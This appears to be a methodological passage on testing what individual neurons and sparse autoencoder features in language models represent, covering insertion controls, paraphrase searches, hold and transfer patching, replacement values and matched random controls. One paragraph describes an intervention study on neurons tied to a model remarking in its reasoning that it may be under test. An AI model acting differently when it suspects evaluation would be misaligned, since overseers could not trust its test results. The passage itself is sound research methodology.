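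They covered 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. One collection contained solutions to difficult mathematics problems and the other contained answers to questions from many fields. For comparison, they used general text, mostly from the web, and cut all the texts into pieces of 64 tokens. In each configuration, they kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between reasoning and other text. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to meet three conditions:

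- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the words and style but keeps the reasoning.

Selection by contrast addresses only the first condition. To test the second, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted them into the other text. This produced the prompts in the two-by-two design that have the cue but not the meaning. The researchers inserted three single tokens at the start, scattered through the text or in place of random words. They also tried two two-token sequences, one three-token sequence, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

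They classified each feature by the largest effect that any type of insertion produced. The last column of the table pools the 1,400 candidates from the 14 configurations in the paper's main results.

| Class | Cohen's d | p | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | below 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 18% |
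| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 26% |

Across all 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes, counting those with small effects. In the 14 main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large effect.

Even so, inserting a few tokens could move a typical candidate about as far as a whole passage of reasoning. The average d from inserting them ranged from 0.52 to 1.47, depending on the configuration, while the average d between real reasoning and other text ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main configurations. The comparison is rough because the standard deviations differ.

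The method favours a "token-driven" result in two ways. A feature counts as token-driven if it responds to at least one of the several types of insertion. The method also compares the modified text with the unmodified text, so a feature that responds to any interruption would count as token-driven. Inserting the same number of random tokens would show whether a feature responds to the chosen words or to any interruption.

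Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour cue words. Suppose a recurring word in reasoning text, such as "wait", moves the hidden state by 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also moves it by about 1 in total, but this movement varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. Many autoencoders keep the number of active features small with a penalty that shrinks every component towards zero. If the penalty takes 0.3 from each one, the cue's component falls to 0.7 and nearly all the others become zero. By the paper's formula, less than 0.3% of the squared size of the spread-out movement remains on average.

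The model is deliberately simple, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their tests. The model depends on the penalty used to train autoencoders, so it gives no reason to expect the same bias in MLP neurons. The insertion test would work for neurons with little change.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that did not respond to the inserted tokens might still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to search for such patterns. They gave it a feature's most activating tokens, reasoning passages that strongly activated the feature, and the activation at each token. Gemini then proposed what the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of test text.

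A false positive is text that contains the proposed pattern but no reasoning. It counted only if the feature's highest activation on that text was more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples. A false negative is a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but changes the vocabulary, syntax or style. It counted only if the feature's highest activation on the paraphrase was below 5% of the same maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had at least three of each.

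In the 14 main configurations, 364 features had passed the insertion test. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these, choosing 20 at random from any configuration that had more than 20. None met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks". They activated on text that used these patterns without reasoning, and barely activated on paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided the patterns.

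The thresholds are reasonable, since a paraphrase counts against a feature only if it removes at least 95% of the activation. The search makes the test strict, because a capable language model is given the activations, gets up to ten attempts, and has to succeed only a few times. Even a feature that nearly everyone would accept as a dog detector might fail such a search. Running the same procedure on features with well-established meanings would show how often a good label passes. It would also help to know what share of the paraphrases silenced each feature, because three out of five is much worse than three out of fifty.

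The procedure also relies on Gemini to keep the reasoning intact when it paraphrases and to leave reasoning out of the false positives. A text that begins "We are given" can easily contain a little reasoning. People could check both by rating the texts without seeing the activations.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Their tests do not rule out that a feature responds partly to cue words and partly to reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many features. In a small additional experiment, they steered one model with three of the features. Accuracy on two difficult benchmarks fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. They do not regard steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

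An experimenter can use the same tests on a set of neurons, with S in place of a feature's activation. For the apology neurons, this means inserting "sorry" into unrelated text, rewording real apologies, and asking a person or a language model to write sentences that should make the neurons respond incorrectly. The experimenter should set the thresholds and the number of attempts before the search begins. Otherwise, whether the search finds an exception will depend on how long it continues, since a long search will nearly always find one.

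### When a set of neurons deserves its name

Controlled prompts show what the neurons can distinguish, but not what usually activates them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages of ordinary text contain an apology, and the target set is strongly active in 80 of these and in 240 of the other 9,900. In a balanced test with 100 passages of each kind, it would respond strongly to about 80 apologies and only two or three other passages, which is an excellent result. But on ordinary text, only 80 of its 320 strong responses, or 25%, occur in passages that contain an apology.

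The experimenter should therefore report both the share of apologies in ordinary text that activate the set (80%) and the share of strong responses in ordinary text that are to apologies (25%). If the second figure is low, "neurons that respond to apologies" is a fair description, but "apology neurons" overstates how specific they are. The experimenter should also read the 240 passages that drew strong responses but are not apologies, because they may share a property that suggests a better name, as repeats and first tokens do for the sink neurons.

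A neuron's name is easier to justify if neurons generally have one meaning each. Researchers have long doubted that they do, and call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* begins by observing that most neurons in ordinary, densely connected networks seem to perform many distinct functions.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, challenged this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the long extracts in the newsletter thezvi, he argues that most neurons have one central concept, often with small offshoots that are related to it. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gave these estimates:

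| Result of the audit | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* defines poles as the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. A neuron whose activity is positive for apologies and negative for train timetables would therefore count as two poles with one function each. This means the finding that 90% of poles have a single main function doesn't apply to 90% of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have a single main function in only about 81% of neurons, and those two functions could still be unrelated. The distinction matters especially for gated neurons, so a trigger experiment should name the pole as well as the neuron.

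Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. In 2023, an earlier project of his at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the increase. But the standard for calling a neuron interpretable may have changed along with the tools. The newsletter thezvi warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Those two numbers come from different models and methods, and the 90% figure counts poles rather than neurons.

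### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example in the dispute is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model. The neuron responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote used it as a standard case of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how to test whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a hidden common property. If that property were sleekness, the neuron should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that they responded only to cats and cars.

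Cammarata now proposes a different common property, a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, the nose of a bullet train and V-shaped flames, while round shapes inhibit it. The images that activate it contain a V but no cats or cars, just as "Forgive me" is an apology without the word "sorry". A comparison of cats and cars with and without a visible V is still missing. If they activate the neuron even without one, it detects more than a shape. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

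He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" and to encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

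The older explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Evidence against superposition would not show that each neuron has one meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could represent each property along its own separate direction without those directions lining up with single neurons. Each neuron would then help represent several properties, even without superposition.

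Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Each step in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is understandable, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". If a label can be widened to cover whatever the neuron responds to, almost no neuron will count as polysemantic.

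A stricter audit would settle on each label first and then use it to predict activations on new text. It should also include random directions as a control, since they looked as meaningful as single units in the BERT study described earlier.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could mean something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. This applies to target sets because the same neuron could help to represent an apology in one combination and something else in another.

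Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of the language model preliminary. The audit's figures depend on the thresholds chosen, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared. Even if the 90% figure is right, a set of ten independently chosen poles would contain at least one exception about 65% of the time.

Control prompts are needed even when neurons respond to only one property of the prompt. In the invented example, the word neurons respond only to the word "sorry", so it would be wrong to call them "apology neurons".

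## Testing whether the effect passes through the chosen neurons

Even if the control prompts show that the target neurons respond to apologies, those neurons may have no influence on the model's next word. To find out, the experimenter has to change their activations directly and measure the output. Two forms of activation patching do this. The hold test keeps the apology in the prompt but holds the neurons at the activations they have without one. The transfer test leaves the apology out but gives the neurons the activations they have with one.

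### The hold test and the transfer test

The experimenter needs held-out pairs of triggered and control prompts, and a number m that summarises the output. For the apology neurons, m could be the score of "quietly" minus the score of "proudly" after "he said". The steps for each pair are:

1. Run the control prompt. Record m and the activation of every target neuron at every token.
2. Run the triggered prompt and record the same things.
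3. For the hold test, rerun the triggered prompt with the target neurons' activations from step 1. Record m.
4. For the transfer test, rerun the control prompt with the target neurons' activations from step 2. Record m.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of neurons.

Let m(T, C) be the result for the triggered prompt with the neurons' control activations, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

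total effect = m(T, T) − m(C, C)

hold effect = m(T, T) − m(T, C)

transfer effect = m(C, T) − m(C, C)

The mediated effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the target set. The hold effect measures it as the amount of the total effect that disappears when the neurons' response is removed. The transfer effect measures it as the change in output that the neurons' response produces on its own.

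To express either effect as a share of the total effect, the experimenter should add up each effect over all pairs before dividing. Suppose one pair has a total effect of 4 and a hold effect of 2, while another has a total effect of 0.1 and a hold effect of 0.2. The pairs' shares are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Dividing the sums gives 2.2/4.1, or 54%.

Copying activations token by token works only if both prompts have the same number of tokens. Copying them only at the last token avoids this problem but can miss much of the effect. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) shows how much earlier tokens can matter, although it edited a direction in the hidden state rather than neurons. It gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation involving a persona called Aura and edited only what the model had stored about its own past replies. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine"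 every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it.

Long replies cause a further problem because the triggered and control runs soon contain different words and no longer match token by token. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by using averages. It examines neurons linked to passages where a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The experiment fixes each of these neurons at its average activation on reasoning without such remarks, throughout the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. This removes the average difference that led to the neuron's selection but keeps its usual contribution. It also removes the neuron's normal variation from token to token. Clipping, as in the experiment on entropy neurons, would have preserved some of that variation.

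### When the two tests disagree

The hold and transfer effects can differ widely. In this invented example, two target sets respond to the same trigger, which has the same total effect in both cases:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Control prompt, m(C, C) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Triggered prompt, m(T, T) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hold test, m(T, C) | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Transfer test, m(C, T) | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Total effect | 4.0 | 4.0 |
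| Hold effect | 3.0 (75%) | 0.4 (10%) |
| Transfer effect | 0.5 (13%) | 3.0 (75%) |
| Interaction (hold − transfer) | 2.5 | −2.6 |

Set A affects the output mainly in combination with something else that the apology changes. For instance, the apology might also activate an attention head, and a later neuron might respond only if both the head and set A have added to the hidden state. Holding set A fixed removes its contribution, so the later neuron doesn't respond and most of the effect disappears. Transferring set A's activations to the control prompt doesn't supply the head's contribution, so the output changes little.

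Other components can produce nearly the same effect as set B, and they can still do so when the experimenter holds set B. They are inactive on the control prompt, so the transferred activations make a large difference there. These components may already respond to the apology before the experimenter holds set B, with the output near its limit. Or they may become more active only when the experimenter holds set B, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect.

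The experimenter can check for self-repair by repeating the hold test with every later head and MLP frozen at its output from the unmodified triggered run. If the hold effect then rises from 0.4 to 2.5, the later components had been compensating for the loss. If it stays small, the result is ambiguous, because freezing also blocks set B's ordinary influence through later layers.

An experimenter who ran only the hold test would attribute most of the effect to set A and almost none to set B, while one who ran only the transfer test would conclude the reverse. When the interaction is large, no single share is correct, so a report should give the figures from both tests.

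### Backup within a target set

One part of a target set can also compensate for the loss of another. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama-2 for units that respond to one kind of fact, such as who runs a company, regardless of which company the question names. Their units are the two factors of each gated neuron and the entries of the MLP's output, so not all of them are neurons in the usual sense. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the units by how well their activations separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others, then set the top 3,000 to zero. Accuracy on held-out questions about new people and things fell notably for most relations, while setting 3,000 random units to zero made little difference.

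Across the 12 relations, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 units set to zero but incorrectly with the top 3,000 set to zero. Setting only the additional 2,000 units to zero caused errors on 25 of these questions. The model failed on the other 78 only when both groups of units were set to zero together. Testing each group separately would have wrongly suggested that neither mattered for those 78 answers.

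### A transfer test on two-step questions

In Cammarata's essay on single-meaning neurons, removing a group of 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much such a result shows, using three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons.

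One of the questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz took the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied them into the run on the two-step question, at the last token only. Across the three models and all the questions they could answer, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

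Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the model's preference for the right answer, by roughly half as much as copying from the matching question. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on information about Simba. A transfer test on a trigger needs the same kind of control, a third prompt that lacks the intended property but differs from the control prompt about as much as the triggered prompt does. For the apology neurons, "I'm glad I found the vase" would work.

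It also helps to record the two scores in m separately, because the same change in m can come from raising one score or lowering the other. The matching activations typically raised the intermediate answer's score by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. When Yavuz instead set a group of neurons to zero, the intermediate answer's score rose by 2.7 and the right answer's fell by 5.4.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that switched the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference alone. This was more common where the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) than where it was confident (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. When the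 two answers start close together, many small changes can reverse their order. Reports should therefore give the starting value of m and its change, as well as whether the answer changed.

Very small effects can come from rounding. These models ran with 16-bit numbers, and repeating some interventions with a different batch size changed the scores by up to 0.5. At that precision, the hold effect of 0.4 for set B would be indistinguishable from rounding error. A useful check is to overwrite the neurons with their own activations from the same run, which should leave m unchanged.

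### What to replace the activations with

In the hold test, the replacement values come from the matched control prompt. Many studies use other values, and each one tests a different claim:

| Replacement | What the result tests |
|---|---|
| Zero | whether the output depends on the neuron being active at all |
| Average over many prompts | whether it matters how the activation differs from its average |
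| Activation from another prompt (resampling) | whether it matters that the activation comes from this prompt |
| Activation from the matched control prompt | whether the change caused by the trigger matters |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 on the control prompt and 2.8 on the triggered one. The hold test lowers the triggered activation by 0.2, to the control value. Setting the activation to zero lowers it by 2.8, and the trigger accounts for only 0.2 of that.

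Another experiment by Yavuz shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the preference by 24%. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average of those, the preference changed by 1% or less. The neurons' activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied between questions by only about 0.1. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital, so the effect of zeroing doesn't show that the neurons store facts about capitals.

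For the two-step questions, by contrast, replacing the neurons' values with those from another question did about as much damage in Qwen3-1.7B as setting them to zero. These neurons' values therefore seem to depend on the question's content.

Resampling is not always the gentler choice. In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for randomly selected attention units, not MLP neurons. In Mistral 7B, the model's most probable next token was correct 60% of the time. Replacing half of the attention units gave these results:

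| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each unit's most common value | 51% |
| Average | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Activations from random or generated text | 18–27% |

Pochinkov and colleagues expect ablation to harm the model both by removing information and by adding noise, since it takes the model outside its usual states. This may explain why resampling did so much damage here and so little in the experiment on capitals. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, while Yavuz took them from questions of the same form. Readers therefore learn little from the word "resampled" unless the report also describes the prompts that supplied the values.

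### Matching the random sets

Most studies match their random sets to the target set by size and layer, but this can leave the random neurons with much weaker interventions. In a hold test, each neuron changes the hidden state by a vector of length

|Δa| × ‖w_out‖

where Δa is the difference between the neuron's triggered and control activations and ‖w_out‖ is its output-weight norm. Suppose a target neuron changes by 2.0 and has a norm of 1.5, so the length is 3.0. A random neuron that changes by 0.1 and has a norm of 1.0 gives a length of 0.1. The intervention on the random neuron is 30 times smaller, so it would be surprising if it did anything.

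Better matching takes four steps:

1. Using the selection prompts, calculate each neuron's average activation and average |Δa|. Take its output-weight norm from the weights.
2. For each target neuron, list the neurons in its layer, outside the target set, that are within 20% of it on all three measures. If a list is too short, widen the limit and report this.
3. Draw one neuron from each list, without repeats, to form a random set of the same size. Do this many times.
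4. Run both tests on each set, using its own recorded activations.

With 50 pairs of prompts, testing 999 random sets takes 99,900 extra model runs. Testing 99 sets takes about a tenth as many, but the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Liu and colleagues averaged over ten random draws, too few to give a p-value below 0.09 for a single relation.

The neurons in these matched sets also respond to the trigger, so they are a stricter control than ordinary random neurons. If holding them does as much as holding the target set, the effect passes through many responsive neurons and the target set is not special. The study of evaluation awareness matched its random neurons by number and layer, but excluded the 50,000 neurons that differed most between the two kinds of reasoning, so the remaining neurons had less of a difference to remove. That control can show that the number of neurons and their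 layers don't explain the effect, but not that other responsive neurons would have had less effect.

When the experimenter adds to activations instead of copying them, it is easy to match the size of the change across neurons. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* divides each change by the neuron's output-weight norm, so every neuron adds a vector of the same length to the hidden state. Random neurons still had some effect. One AI rater's average score for social distance rose from 1.12 without steering to 2.96 with the target neuron, but it also reached 2.00 with one of the three random neurons. Nearly half of the apparent effect could therefore come from adding a vector of that length through any neuron.

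Comparing against random neurons matters most when the outcome is easy to produce by accident. In one sweep of a language model, the experimenters pushed each of its 442,368 MLP neurons alone, first up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. At that rate, an experimenter who pushed 50 random neurons in one direction, one at a time, would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that changed the model's stated identity. The rate would differ for other models and other strengths of push, so experimenters should measure it in their own set-up before using it as a baseline.

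*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also finds that certain prompts, and even some ordinary conversations, can move a model away from its usual assistant persona. Finding a neuron that makes a model claim to be a pirate is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents pirates.

### Effects on other outputs

A target set can outperform the random sets and still affect much more than the intended output. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured such side effects for the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which trait each one describes. For each trait, they selected the MLP neurons whose weighted input sums best separated its statements from the others. To change an answer, they set the neurons for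 the new trait to very high values and those for the correct trait to very low ones.

Target success is the share of trials in which the answer changes to the intended trait. Spillover is the share in which it changes to some other wrong trait. If the statement describes extraversion and the experimenter is aiming for agreeableness, an answer of "conscientiousness" counts as spillover. Harada and Hamada measured both in two places, a probe on the hidden state and the answer that the model generates:

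| | Probe | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | top 30% in layer 16 | top 30% in the whole model |
| Target success | above 80% for some traits | up to roughly 50% |
| Spillover | low | about as large as target success for agreeableness and negative emotionality |

Changing only the neurons in layer 16 gave close to zero target success for the generated answer, although interventions in that layer had changed the probe's output a lot. The probe uses the hidden state that these neurons directly add to, but the answer also depends on all the later layers. A mediation test should therefore measure the model's output and not rely on a probe.

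Harada and Hamada compared the top 10% of neurons for each trait and found that every pair of sets overlapped far less than random sets would, for which the Jaccard index is about 0.05. This is partly a result of the selection rule, because a neuron that ranks the statements about one trait highest has to rank the others lower. Even with so little overlap, attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead.

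The paper reports no interventions on random neurons, which is a serious gap when the target set is 30 per cent of the model's MLP neurons, or about 138,000. Forcing that many neurons to extreme values might change the answers whatever the neurons represent, and the model might tend to answer "extraversion" whenever something disturbs it.

Liu and colleagues tested how removing each relation's target set affected accuracy on all the other relations. Setting the units for "father" to zero also lowered accuracy on "mother", which isn't surprising, since the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units. But removing the units for star constellations also harmed answers about which continent a landmark is on. Removing the units for a person's sport harmed answers about the position they play, but removing the units for position did not harm answers about the sport.

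Removing the units for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the smaller Llama-2 model, accuracy on "mother" improved when Liu and colleagues removed the units for any of five other relations. Removing the units for company bosses slightly improved answers about company headquarters, even though the two sets overlapped considerably. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to side effects, so experimenters have to measure them. An average over all other tasks can hide these effects because gains and losses cancel. The side effects also differed between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

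Removing large sets also tends to have broader effects. When Liu and colleagues removed units, accuracy on other relations usually stayed stable until they had removed about 3,000 to 10,000. Removing the top 50,000 units for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, so that set probably included units the model needs for almost any answer.

Testing both lower and higher activations of the same neurons helps distinguish a specific role from general damage. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, using models that recognise emotions in speech. Setting the neurons for an emotion to zero made the models worse at recognising it, and multiplying the neurons' activations by a number above 1 made the models better at it. General damage could explain the losses but not the gains. This pair of tests is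 still weaker than the hold and transfer tests, because multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero and so can't reproduce a trigger activating an inactive neuron.

Zhao and colleagues also found that neurons selected separately in different languages hardly overlapped. The relation units that Liu and colleagues chose with English prompts were less language-specific, since removing them lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

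### Combining the results

The table shows what an experimenter can claim from each pattern of results. "Large" means a share of the total effect above a threshold set in advance. "Random sets" are the matched sets described above.

| Hold effect | Transfer effect | Random sets | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Small effects | Much of the trigger's effect on this output passes through the target set. |
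| Large | Small | Small effects | The effect depends on the target set's response, but only in combination with other changes caused by the trigger. |
| Small | Large | Small effects | The target set can produce the effect, but other components can produce it too. |
| Small | Small | Small effects | There is no evidence that much of the effect passes through the target set, even if it responds to the trigger. |
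| Large | Large | Equally large effects | Many neurons carry the effect, or the intervention disturbs the model in general. The target set is not special. |
| Opposite to the total effect | Opposite to the total effect | Small effects | The target set offsets part of the trigger's effect, as entropy neuron 11.2378 does. |
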